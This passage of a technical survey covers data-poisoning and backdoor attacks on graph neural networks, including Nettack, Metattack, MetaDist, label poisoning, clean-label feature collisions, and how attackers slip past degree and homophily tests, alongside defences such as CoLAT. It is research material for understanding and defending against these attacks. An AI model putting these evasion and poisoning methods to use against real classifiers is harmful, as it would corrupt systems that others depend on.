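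According to Zhang and colleagues, a poisoned node's clean neighbours already account for its label, so the network learns to rely little on the trigger. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12–42% of the three most important nodes behind a poisoned node's prediction. Clean neighbours would similarly hinder a collision by keeping the poison's representation close to the base class. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses training nodes that are hard for a clean network to classify and triggers designed to dominate the prediction.

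### Pre-trained graph encoders

A published, pretrained graph network is the closest counterpart to a frozen image network. But even with fixed weights, its representations can change, because the graph is one of its inputs.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPromptShield*, pre-trained networks on clean graphs and froze them. The victim then adapted them to a new graph by training a final layer and a prompt, which here is a learned addition to the node features. In one set-up with five labelled papers per class, accuracy on Cora fell from 66.4% on the clean graph to 36.8% after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The victim used the altered graph for both training and testing, so the result does not separate poisoning from the direct effect of the altered edges during testing. One of Song and colleagues' defences uses labels guessed by a classifier that ignores the edges. With this defence,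 accuracy in the same type of test was 57.8% on the clean graph and 58.8% on the altered one.

Some pre-trained models couple nodes over much longer distances than a two-layer GCN. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, tested six public models. One of them, OpenGraph, derives its node representations from a singular value decomposition of the whole adjacency matrix, so an edge far from the target can in principle change the target's representation. In a test-time attack, changing a tenth of the edges reduced OpenGraph's accuracy by 15% of its original value, five times the effect of random changes. An attacker may therefore need many edits to exploit this coupling.

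Two recent backdoor attacks avoid the moving target by aiming at something other than a node. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first stores the representations of some ordinary nodes from the pre-training graphs. A generator then learns to produce three trigger nodes that, once attached to any given node, bring its representation close to one of the stored ones. For a frozen encoder φ, a stored representation e and a graph G with the trigger attached at node i, it maximises

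sim(φ(G with trigger at i), e),

where sim is the cosine similarity. This is close to the collision objective, with e as a fixed point. But the attacker alters the node that the victim will misclassify, and there is no poison whose label moves the boundary.

Luo and colleagues also found that most weights of a pre-trained GCN changed only slightly when a victim fine-tuned it. A collision computed on the published encoder might therefore survive fine-tuning. However, a few weights changed considerably, and they did not test a collision between two nodes.

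*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that match each node's representation to a representation of its text. The method pulls poisoned nodes towards the average text representation of the attacker's chosen class. The attacker can also move that average, because they supply the text encoder. An earlier attack that changed only the graph succeeded in 26–43% of cases on three such models and two datasets. Lin and colleagues attribute this low success rate to the node's unchanged text, which keeps its representation near its original class, much as clean neighbours do.

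### Reaching the target through its neighbours

Coupling also helps an attacker who can't edit the target's own features or links but can edit nodes around it. For example, a fraudster might take over some accounts to change how a classifier labels another account. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack.

The indirect version of Nettack made changes only at five randomly chosen neighbours of each target, up to a budget of the target's number of links plus two. After training on the altered graph, a GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML, 62% on Citeseer and 86% on PolBlogs. Without an attack, it classified 90% correctly on Cora-ML. The indirect attack worked, but it did less damage on all three graphs than adding random links directly to the target.

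Averaging explains much of this weakness. In a two-layer network, a change near a neighbour is first diluted in the neighbour's average and then again in the target's. The blogs in PolBlogs have about 27 links each, so each neighbour has little weight, which may be why the indirect attack did worst there. The indirect attack also requires more knowledge of the graph. On Cora-ML, a direct attack was still effective when the attacker had seen only 10% of the graph, whereas the indirect attack needed about 75%.

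The target's representation can still change even if the attacker is forbidden from editing the target's own links. To produce a collision, the attacker also has to avoid changes near the target's neighbours, or account for how those changes affect the target when computing the gap between the two nodes' representations.

### Collisions that need no attack

Graph networks give some different nodes the same representation without any interference. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, explain when this happens by comparing the networks with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older method for telling graphs apart:

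1. Give every node a colour that stands for its features.
2. Give every node a new colour determined by its current colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours.
3. Repeat the second step until it no longer separates any more nodes.

Each repetition takes in nodes one step further away, as a network layer does. If two nodes have the same colour after two repetitions, a two-layer network of this kind gives them the same representation, whatever its weights. *Distance Encoding* (2020) gives the example of regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. If the nodes have no distinctive features, these networks give them all the same representation.

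Networks that take averages merge even more nodes, because an average does not preserve the number of neighbours. In the earlier example, p has the value 0.1 and one neighbour with 0.3, so its average is 0.2. A node with the value 0.1 and three neighbours with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same average. Xu and colleagues prove that a plain average cannot distinguish two neighbourhoods in which the same features occur in the same proportions.

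*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* shows how much losing the number of neighbours can matter. In its tests on two sets of Reddit discussion graphs, every node had the same feature. Networks that averaged the features of each node's neighbours scored exactly 50% with two classes and 20% with five, no better than guessing, while networks that added them up scored 92.4% and 57.5%. A standard GCN would keep some information about the number of neighbours, because its weights depend on it.

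Existing collisions like these are rarely useful to an attacker. If the target already has the same representation as a node of the base class, the classifier must give both the same label, so it already gets one of them wrong. The attacker also wants to change the prediction for a particular target, which may not collide with any base-class node. Xu and colleagues note that averaging loses little information when features are varied and rarely repeat. Each paper in the Cora dataset has 1,433 word features, so collisions there are probably rare. Two nodes with the same features and neighbourhoods also look alike to a careful labeller, whereas a poison image looks different from its target.

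Representations can also become similar through over-smoothing, which *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) describes as the tendency of node representations to become more alike as a network gains layers. If p is joined to t in the four-node example, ten rounds of averaging bring all four nodes to within about 0.03 of each other. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (Zhang, Higham and Deidda, 2025) reports that typical networks already lose accuracy with ten layers. Over-smoothing does not help a targeted attacker, because it affects nodes throughout the graph and the victim can avoid it by using two layers.

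### A collision that retraining cannot undo

An attacker can also create a collision that holds for every set of weights. A GCN does not keep a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, so two linked nodes with exactly the same other neighbours get the same representation, even if their own features differ.

In the four-node example, the attacker can connect p to t and u, and remove the edge between p and v. The target t and the poison p then both average the features of t, u and p, which gives (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.567. In the full GCN formula, the rows of Â for p and t become identical, so their representations match after every layer. The attacker doesn't need a fractional edge or a surrogate model, and the victim cannot separate the two nodes by retraining all the layers.

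If the two nodes start out unlinked and have no neighbours in common, the number of changes needed is

d_t + d_p + 1,

where d_t and d_p are their numbers of links. The attacker adds one link from the poison to the target and one to each of the target's neighbours, then removes all the poison's old links. Every change is at the poison. If the poison starts with only one link, the total is d_t + 2, which equals the budget in Zügner and colleagues' tests.

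An exact collision guarantees only that the two nodes get the same prediction. The poison is now one of the target's neighbours, so the victim's network may misclassify the poison instead of giving the target the base label. A network that processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours could still distinguish the two nodes. The attack also moves the target from 0.8 to 0.567, which may change its prediction even without the poison's label. The poison's words are unchanged, but its citations are now those of a paper from another field, so a careful labeller might no longer give it the base label.

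## When does an altered graph still deserve its labels?

Clean-label attacks on images usually limit pixel changes to keep the labels correct. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well such limits hide a change. They showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255 per pixel value, but spotted more than 80% of the images altered by 8/255, the usual limit for poisons.

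The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so an ordinary labeller might notice less. Even a labeller who notices specks on a photograph of a gull will still label it a gull. A limit of 8/255 therefore usually keeps the label correct even though people can see the change, except for the occasional poison with visible traces of its target.

Zügner and colleagues point out that nobody can check a large graph by eye. Graphs also differ from photographs in what the labeller looks at. People label a photograph from the same pixels that the network receives, but they label a paper in a citation graph by its subject, which depends on the paper itself. A false citation link in the dataset does not change what the paper is about, so in one sense the label stays correct whatever the attacker does to the edges. But someone who had only the altered graph might reasonably choose a different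 label. Researchers have proposed several rules for keeping an altered graph plausible.

### Counting changed edges

The simplest rule limits the number of changed edges, but it ignores how many edges a node originally had. Even Nettack's budget, which is the target's number of links plus two, allows four changes to a paper with two citation links. That is enough to remove both links and add two to papers in another field. A budget for the whole graph can be looser still. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) notes that 5% of the edges in Cora is 263 changes, which the attacker can place anywhere. These budgets let an attacker replace a node's whole neighbourhood, whereas a pixel limit keeps every part of an image close to the original.

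### Preserving the degree distribution

A node's degree is its number of links. In many real graphs, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many, and the share of nodes with degree x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), a power law. Nettack rejects changes that disturb this pattern too much. For each graph, it estimates

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(d_i/(d_min − ½))

from the n nodes whose degree d_i is at least d_min. It then compares how well a single power law fits the degrees of both graphs with how well two separate ones do:

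Λ = 2[ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together)].

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the fit is better. If Λ is near zero, two separate power laws fit hardly any better than one. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

An ordinary significance test would use a threshold of 3.84, nearly a thousand times higher. Only 5% of untouched pairs of graphs drawn from the same power law exceed that value, so false alarms are rare. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing it than about false alarms, so they chose a threshold that 95% of untouched pairs would exceed.

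The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the altered graph is a copy of the original and not a new draw. With 2,000 nodes in the calculation, estimates of α − 1 from two independent draws would typically differ by about 3%. The threshold allows only about 0.2%, but a copy with a handful of changed edges can stay within that, especially if some changes add edges and others remove them.

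An attacker can also alter the graph without changing any degree. Gosch and colleagues describe a swap that does this. Suppose papers i and j are linked and both are about genetics, while u and v are linked and both are about neural networks. The attacker replaces the links i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j. All four papers keep their degrees, so Λ is zero, but two links within a subject have become two links between subjects. Repeating the swap could turn most of the graph's links into links between subjects while Λ stays at zero.

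*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. The same swap also leaves assortativity unchanged if i has the same degree as u, and j has the same degree as v.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can easily get around statistical tests. Of the four tests they examined, two measure degrees, one measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one measures how similar neighbours' features are. Their attacker found four times as many harmful edges as needed, then added those that affected the test least. On Cora, this lowered the tests' scores by 64–100% and reduced the attack's effect by at most two percentage points. At the ordinary 5% significance level, no test flagged the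 attack until it had increased the number of edges in the graph by more than 10%. With Nettack's much lower threshold, a test should flag the attack sooner.

False edges that pass a degree test can still be easy to find by other means. Jo and colleagues trained a detector to score how well each edge fits the rest of the graph. After Metattack altered Cora, the detector ranked a random false edge as more suspicious than a random real one 89% of the time. Comparing the words of the two linked papers scored 84% on the same measure, and a model that used only degrees scored 55%, little better than chance.

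### Adding only plausible words

Zügner and colleagues use a different rule for word features. They first record which words occur together in at least one paper. Let S be the set of words already in a paper, and let d_j be the number of different words that word j has occurred with. The score of a new word i is

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{j∈S} E_ij/d_j,

where E_ij is 1 if i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise. This is the probability of arriving at i by picking a random word from the paper and then a random word that has occurred with it. The attacker may add i only if its score is more than half the highest possible score, which belongs to a word that has occurred with every word in S.

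For example, suppose a paper contains "neuron", which has occurred with 4 other words, "backpropagation", which has occurred with 5, and "method", which has occurred with 100. The highest possible score is (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/100)/3 ≈ 0.153, so the threshold is about 0.077.

| New word has occurred with | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "neuron" and "method" | 0.087 | Yes |
| "backpropagation" and "method" | 0.070 | No |
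| "method" only | 0.003 | No |

The rule gives little weight to "method" because a word that appears with almost everything says little about what else belongs in the paper.

The rule does make the changes look more natural. Without it, the words that Nettack changed most often in neural-network papers included "david" and "efforts", which hardly any of those papers had used. With it, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already appeared in at least 25 of the papers. But probabilistic models are another class in the same dataset, so adding "bayesian" and "inference" to a neural-network paper might lead a labeller to choose that class. Adding "david" would look odder but wouldn't change the paper's subject.

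The rule also lets the attacker remove any word, because removing a word can't create a new combination. The attacker could therefore delete "neuron" and "backpropagation" from the example paper, leaving only "method".

### Injected nodes and homophily

An attacker can add new nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, instead of altering existing ones. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues compared this with changing edges in attacks at test time. In their first theorem, they show that injecting nodes into the graph can do at least as much damage as changing edges, with no larger a budget, if the network is fixed and has no non-linear functions and both attackers choose the best possible changes.

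The argument replaces each edge that the first attacker would add between nodes u and v with a new node w linked to both. The second attacker gives w features that have the same effect on u's prediction as the edge, then adjusts them to do more damage. However, the first attacker's budget counts single edges, while the second's counts whole nodes, each with several links and features of the attacker's choice.

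This freedom makes the injected nodes easier to detect. As the attacker optimises w's features, they become less similar to u's. This damages homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. An attacker does not know every node's class, so Chen and colleagues measure homophily through features:

h_u = cos(X_u, Σ_j X_j/√(d_j d_u)).

The sum runs over u's neighbours, and cos is the cosine similarity between u's features and this weighted total.

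A defender can exploit the damage to homophily by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. The second theorem concerns a defender who deletes every edge whose two nodes are no more similar than the least similar linked pair in the clean graph. Against this defender, injection does no more damage than the edge changes it replaced. The proof assumes that each node's features directly encode its class, but real data is much less tidy. By the third theorem, an attacker whose objective also rewards homophily among the injected nodes does at least as much damage against this defender as one whose objective does not.

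In tests on Cora, the most accurate homophily-based defence classified 85.7% of the nodes correctly before any attack. Five injection attacks reduced this only to 83–84%. Adding the homophily reward to the same attacks reduced it to 42–57%, below the 61.8% achieved by a network that did not use the edges.

Preserving homophily thus helps an attacker get past a filter, but it does not show that the labels are still correct. The injected nodes may have no labels, but their links can change what the graph implies about neighboring nodes. Homophily is also of little use for judging attacks on existing edges, because these attacks hardly change it. Gosch and colleagues note that an attacker can link a node to members of another class that have similar features.

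### Random graphs with known answers

To find out when altering a graph changes a node's true class, Gosch and colleagues needed to compute the correct labels for any altered graph. So they used random graphs with 1,000 nodes and two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. These values match Cora and give a node about three links within its class and fewer than one outside it. Each node's features follow a normal distribution around its class mean, and the two class means are K standard deviations apart.

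Since all the probabilities are known, a node's most likely class can be computed from its features and links. No classifier can do better on average than one that always predicts this class, so Gosch and colleagues treat it as the node's true class.

A few links can change which class a node most likely belongs to. Each link to a node of class B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. A node with three links to class A and one to class B has odds of 4.2² to 1, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Two new links to class B make the odds even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 in favour of B. Informative features can outweigh the effect of these links. If a node's features lie exactly at the mean of class A, they multiply the odds in favour of A by e^(K²/2). This factor is only 1.6 when K = 1, but it is 90 when K = 3, which is about the same effect as three links.

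Gosch and colleagues linked nodes to members of the other class and counted how many changed their true class:

| K | Best accuracy from features alone | 1 new link | 2 new links | 3 new links | 4 new links | Degree + 2 new links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 73.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
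| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

The last column is Nettack's budget. When K = 1, using all of it to add links to the other class changes the true class of almost every node. A classifier that keeps its original prediction for such a node is wrong, and Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to a weak attack and 11.4% of its measured robustness to Nettack.

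Published success rates may therefore count some correct predictions as successful attacks. With the budget in the last column, Nettack left 1% of its targets on Cora-ML correctly classified. Nobody can compute how many of those targets had changed class in this sense, because the probabilities behind a real citation graph are unknown. The features-only accuracy of 61.8% on Cora suggests that links matter there too, though Cora has seven classes and the random graphs have two.

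But this doesn't explain all of the GCN's errors. Gosch and colleagues also found many nodes whose prediction changed while their true class did not. On Cora-ML, they found that some predictions stayed the same even after the true class had changed. A typical paper with one link needed more than ten new links to a single other subject before the GCN changed its prediction. They also found that when networks are ranked by their robustness to strong attacks, the order is the same whether or not the ranking accounts for changes in the true class. With weak attacks, the order may differ.

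Links on the random graphs are real evidence about a node's class, unlike the small pixel changes in a poison image. In the earlier four-node example, the attacker could link the poison to four distant nodes that resembled the target. If those nodes belonged to the target's class, the links would multiply the odds that the poison belongs to that class by 4.2⁴, or about 311, in this model. The poison's label would then probably be wrong. To keep it correct, the attacker would have to find changes that affect the victim's network more than they affect the evidence.

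A strict definition of a clean-label attack on a node-classification graph therefore needs two conditions:

1. Every labelled training node still deserves its label, including any whose neighbourhood the attacker changed in passing.
2. The target still deserves its original class.

On images, the second condition holds automatically because the attacker does not alter the target.

### Molecules and other separate graphs

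In graph classification, changing a single edge can change what the graph represents. Hexane is a chain of six carbon atoms. If the graph leaves out hydrogen atoms, as is common, adding an edge between the two ends of the chain turns it into cyclohexane, a ring. Long exposure to hexane can damage the nerves, but cyclohexane is not known to, so even an attack limited to one edge can make a toxicity label wrong.

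In other ways, clean labels are easier to check here. Changing one molecule does not affect the label of any other, and a laboratory can in principle test the altered molecule if it is stable enough to make. A program can check some labels after every change, such as the number of disconnected pieces in a graph. Gosch and colleagues credit Dai and colleagues (2018) with using an exact reference classifier in this way to generate label-preserving changes to random graphs.

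### What "clean-label" has meant on graphs

Research on graph attacks mostly uses "clean-label" in the weaker sense that the attacker does not change any labels. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, take molecules that already belong to the class they want the network to predict, add a trigger and keep the labels. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses the same definition. For single nodes, *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) avoids changing labels because a mismatch between content and label is easy to spot by hand. Zhang and colleagues define the setting as one in which the attacker cannot alter node labels.

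Altering a graph can make its label wrong even if the label is left unchanged. Xu and Picek's trigger rewires a random group of atoms, linking each pair with 80% probability. The group is a fifth of the size of an average molecule. In MUTAG, where molecules have about 18 atoms, the trigger therefore has about four atoms with five bonds between them. Such tight clusters are rare in real molecules because their bonds are highly strained, so the altered graph may represent a different substance or one that could not exist.

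Xu and Picek describe the altered molecules as consistent with their labels but do not report asking a chemist. They suggest an automatic check that would use a tool for explaining a network's predictions to find the substructures typical of each class, then flag any molecule without them. They left testing their attack against such checks to future work. Even this check would rely on what a network has learned and would not test the molecule's real chemical effects.

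Zügner, Gosch, Jo and their respective colleagues do not report asking people to relabel altered graphs, and no published study seems to have done so. For images, Gosch and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who used human labellers to find altered pictures whose true class had changed although the classifier's prediction had not. Chemists could judge altered molecules one at a time in much the same way. For a citation graph, researchers would first have to decide whether to show labellers the paper itself or only its altered words and links.

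## How are graphs poisoned instead, and where has feature collision been used on them?

Most attacks on graphs search directly for the most damaging edge changes instead of using feature collision. Two methods from the Technical University of Munich established this approach. Nettack (2018) attacks one node at a time, and Metattack (2019) raises the error rate across the whole graph.

### Nettack tests every allowed change

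Nettack's attacker wants the victim's network to give a target node t any wrong class. Zügner and colleagues plan the attack on a simplified GCN. Without the non-linear function between its layers, the network's class scores are simply

Â²XW,

where W is a single table of weights. If c′ is the target's current class, the attacker tries to maximise

L = max over c ≠ c′ of [Â²XW]_tc − [Â²XW]_tc′.

The simplified network misclassifies the target as soon as L is above zero. The attack then runs as follows:

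1. Train the simplified network on the clean graph and keep its weights W.
2. List the links and words the attacker may change, leaving out changes that would break the rules on degrees and word combinations.
3. Compute L after each change on its own.
4. Make the change that gives the highest L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The victim then trains an ordinary GCN on the altered graph. Step 3 is fast because only one row of Â² affects the target's scores, and most of that row is zero. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry after a flip without recomputing the matrix.

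The four-node example shows how the search behaves. The target t has the value 0.9 and is linked to u, with 0.7. The node p has 0.1 and is linked to v, with 0.3. The network takes plain averages twice, which puts the target at 0.8, and the attacker wants to push it below a boundary at 0.5. The attacker may make three changes, all at the target:

| Change | Target's value if made first | If made second | If made third |
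|---|---|---|---|
| Link t to p | **0.600** | – | – |
| Link t to v | 0.622 | 0.542 | **0.433** |
| Remove the link from t to u | 0.900 | **0.467** | – |

At first, removing the link to u would help the target, because it would leave t with only its own high value. After t gains a link to p, the same removal becomes the best choice and moves the target across the boundary. Nettack finds this removal because it retests every option after each change.

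After the third change, t, p and v are linked only to one another, so a GCN gives all three the same representation. The attack has produced an exact collision even though its objective contains no feature distance. This would rarely happen on a large graph.

In the real tests, Zügner and colleagues used five random splits of each graph and 40 targets per split, all of which the simplified network had classified correctly. Ten were its most confident predictions, ten its least confident, and twenty random. The attack left a GCN with almost none of these targets right, and it also worked against quite different models. On Cora-ML, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 84% to 17% for a Column Network, another type of GNN, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the edges and ignores the words. The Column Network did better on PolBlogs, where it still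 classified 47% correctly.

Well-connected targets were only slightly harder to attack. After the attack, the victim model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100. But the number of changes the attacker may make grows with the target's number of links, so it could make over a hundred changes for each target in the second group.

Nettack chooses its changes using weights trained on the clean graph, yet it still works after the victim retrains the model, probably because the false links are still attached to the target at prediction time. Direct attacks were almost as reliable against a GCN that the victim had not retrained. Much of Nettack's success in poisoning tests may therefore come from changing the target's own input, which the image attacks do not allow.

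### Metattack differentiates through training

To damage the whole classifier, Zügner and Günnemann had to account for training. Their method treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and computes a meta-gradient, which measures how changing each entry would affect the trained model.

The attacker knows the labels of the training nodes only. A first model therefore guesses labels for all the other nodes, and the attacker tries to raise the loss on these guesses, L_self. Each round has four steps:

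1. Start a surrogate from new random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. Compute the gradient g_uv of L_self with respect to every entry A_uv, working back through all 100 steps.
3. Give each pair of nodes the score g_uv(1 − 2A_uv).
4. Flip the allowed pair with the highest score.

The second step uses the fact that every training step depends on the graph. If the surrogate's weights after k steps are θ_k and its learning rate is α, then

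dθ_(k+1)/dA = dθ_k/dA − α · d/dA [∇_θ L_train(θ_k; A)].

The factor in the third step is 1 for an unlinked pair and −1 for a linked one, because removing an edge lowers A_uv. An unlinked pair with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.4, and a linked pair with a gradient of −0.6 scores 0.6, so the attacker removes the linked pair's edge first. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML takes 399 rounds, or about 40,000 training steps.

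The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph with 5% of its edges changed:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Random links between classes and random deletions within them | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, using only the known labels | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
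| Metattack, using guessed labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

A gradient that treats the weights as fixed is almost useless here and does worse than random changes, although the random attacker in this test knew every node's true class. Guessing labels weakened Metattack only slightly, since giving it the true labels of all nodes helped only on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, the altered edges left the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignores edges.

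Zügner and Günnemann then measured the damage to the graph and the damage to the weights separately. They altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and compared weights trained on the clean graph with weights trained on the altered one. The weights from the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one. The weights from the altered graph gave only 52% on the clean graph. Metattack thus works through training, as image poisoning does, and hardly at all through the edges present at prediction time.

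It is not clear what makes the chosen edges so harmful. About 71% of the changes on Cora-ML add a link between papers from different classes, but the random attack adds such links too and does far less damage. The added edges also have fairly ordinary positions in the graph, though they are slightly more likely to connect nodes that have few links and are far apart.

It is also unclear how much training an attacker should simulate. Simulating 10 training steps instead of 100 raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 24.5% to 29.7%, but lowered it on Citeseer from 34.6% to 29.9%. Longer simulations may fit one training run too closely, as with MetaPoison on images.

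The two methods differ from the original image attack in several ways:

| | Poison Frogs | Nettack | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One image gets a chosen class | One node gets any wrong class | More errors across the graph |
| Attacker's model | The victim's frozen network | A linear surrogate | A linear surrogate, retrained after every flip |
| Use of gradients | To move pixels | To rank changes to words | To rank changes to edges |
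| Small steps | Yes | No | No |
| Accounts for training | No | No | Yes |
| Feature collision | Yes | No | No |

Metattack's closest relative among the image attacks is therefore MetaPoison.

### Why the changes gather around labelled nodes

Metattack rarely changes edges between two unlabelled nodes. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted its changes on Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes had labels. About 81% of all node pairs consisted of two unlabelled nodes, but on average less than one of Metattack's roughly 182 changes involved such a pair. A relaxation attack that ignores training made about two thirds of its changes to these pairs.

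The cause is that the training loss includes only the labelled nodes. In a two-layer GCN, an edge more than two steps from every labelled node has no effect on that loss, so it cannot change the weights. It can still change predictions directly, but the training part of the meta-gradient is much larger and determines how edges are ranked. Two tests by Yoon and colleagues support this. More changes fell between unlabelled nodes when they removed the training part by fixing the surrogate's weights, and also when they gave the surrogate more labels.

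They regard the pattern as a bias that makes the attack miss useful edges, but fixing the weights also made the attack much weaker. Some of the concentration is probably unavoidable, since to corrupt the weights an attacker has to reach the nodes the victim trains on.

Their repair, Metacon, keeps the training part and adds the unlabelled nodes to it. The attacker makes a second copy of the graph with some edges missing, then trains the surrogate to learn the known labels, give each unlabelled node similar predictions in both copies, and keep the predictions for different nodes apart. A second version compares the columns of the prediction table instead of every pair of nodes, which reduces memory use on Cora from 22.4 GB to 6.3 GB. With 5% of edges changed, this version reduced a GCN's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points more than Metattack did on four graphs. These gains are small,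 given that repeated runs often differed by about a point.

### Spending the budget on undecided nodes

Metattack also wastes changes on nodes that the surrogate model already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues found this problem in test-time attacks that use the same loss. The loss is steepest for nodes misclassified with high confidence, so edges near them get high scores.

*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) compares how strongly a single node contributes to the gradient under different losses. Let q be the probability the surrogate gives to the node's guessed label. The contribution is 2(1 − q) under the usual loss and 2q(1 − q) under the loss of an earlier attack, GraD, which uses q instead of log q.

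Their own attack, MetaDist, uses two models. A teacher that has learned from the clean graph supplies a probability for every class, and a student trains on the altered graph. The attacker looks for edges that maximise

Σ_c q_c log(q_c/p_c),

where q_c is the student's probability for class c and p_c the teacher's. With two classes and a teacher that is 90% sure of the guessed label, the contributions are:

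| Loss | Student gives the guessed label 50% | Student gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| GraD | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| MetaDist | 1.10 | 0.13 |

Like GraD, MetaDist gives little weight to the lost node, but it gives more weight than GraD does to the undecided one. After each change to the graph, the attacker also updates the teacher with one step along the student's training gradient, to keep the teacher's guidance current. Fully retraining the teacher on the altered graph would make it a copy of the student, leaving no difference between the two to maximise.

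Peng and Xu tested the attacks on a GCN with 5% of the edges changed. The figures are the accuracy that remained:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Metattack | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Metacon, cheaper version | 76.9% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

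MetaDist does the most damage on all four graphs. On Cora, most of its advantage over Metattack comes from its loss, since replacing it with a more common measure of the difference between teacher and student raised accuracy to 75.0%. With a fixed teacher, accuracy was 68.4%.

Results are less consistent between laboratories. In this test, Metacon did slightly worse than Metattack on Cora, whereas Yoon and colleagues had found that it did better. Yoon and colleagues also measured 76.8% accuracy on Cora after GraD, seven points higher than Peng and Xu's result. That difference is larger than most of the improvements these papers report.

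### A few wrong labels

An attacker who can change labels needs far fewer changes. Lingam and colleagues (2024) developed two such attacks, NTK and SMulti. Both replace the GNN with a simpler model whose behaviour after training is easier to compute. NTK switches labels between two classes, and SMulti switches them among any number of classes.

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) tested both attacks on Cora-ML in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*. When SMulti changed 28 training labels, 10% of the total, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 82.7% to 66.7%. Metattack's 399 edges lowered a GCN's accuracy on the same citation data by about eight points, in a somewhat different set-up. Labels are scarce in this kind of training, and each one influences the predictions for many unlabelled nodes.

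This is the opposite of a clean-label attack because it works only if nobody checks the labels. A careful labeller who read the 28 papers would correct their labels.

Bissessur and colleagues' defence, CoLAT, looks for labels that don't fit their surroundings. It repeats four steps during training:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second network that learns to give linked nodes similar representations if they share a label and dissimilar ones if they do not.
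3. Find the labelled nodes that fit worst with their neighbours.
4. Replace each of their labels with the one the classifier considers least likely, excluding the current label.

The fourth step deliberately trains the classifier on implausible labels to prepare it for an attacker who does the same. Some of the replacements also happen to be correct. In one run with 28 poisoned labels, CoLAT restored ten of them but changed 13 clean labels to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by 12 points, even though the number of wrong labels had grown to 31, so the benefit cannot come only from cleaning the data. Using the second network once, as a filter before training, helped much less.

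The gains are largest under heavy attack. These are the accuracies on Cora-ML with SMulti:

| Labels changed | Ordinary GCN | CoLAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 35.6% | 67.4% |

CoLAT relies on linked nodes usually sharing a class. On Actor, a graph of film actors in which linked nodes often have different classes, it did no better than an ordinary GCN against NTK, though it still helped somewhat against SMulti.

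The same signal could expose a collision. If an attacker rewires a correctly labelled poison so that most of its neighbours belong to the target's class, its label will be inconsistent with its neighbourhood, just as a false label would be, and CoLAT would probably select it.

### Defences against altered edges

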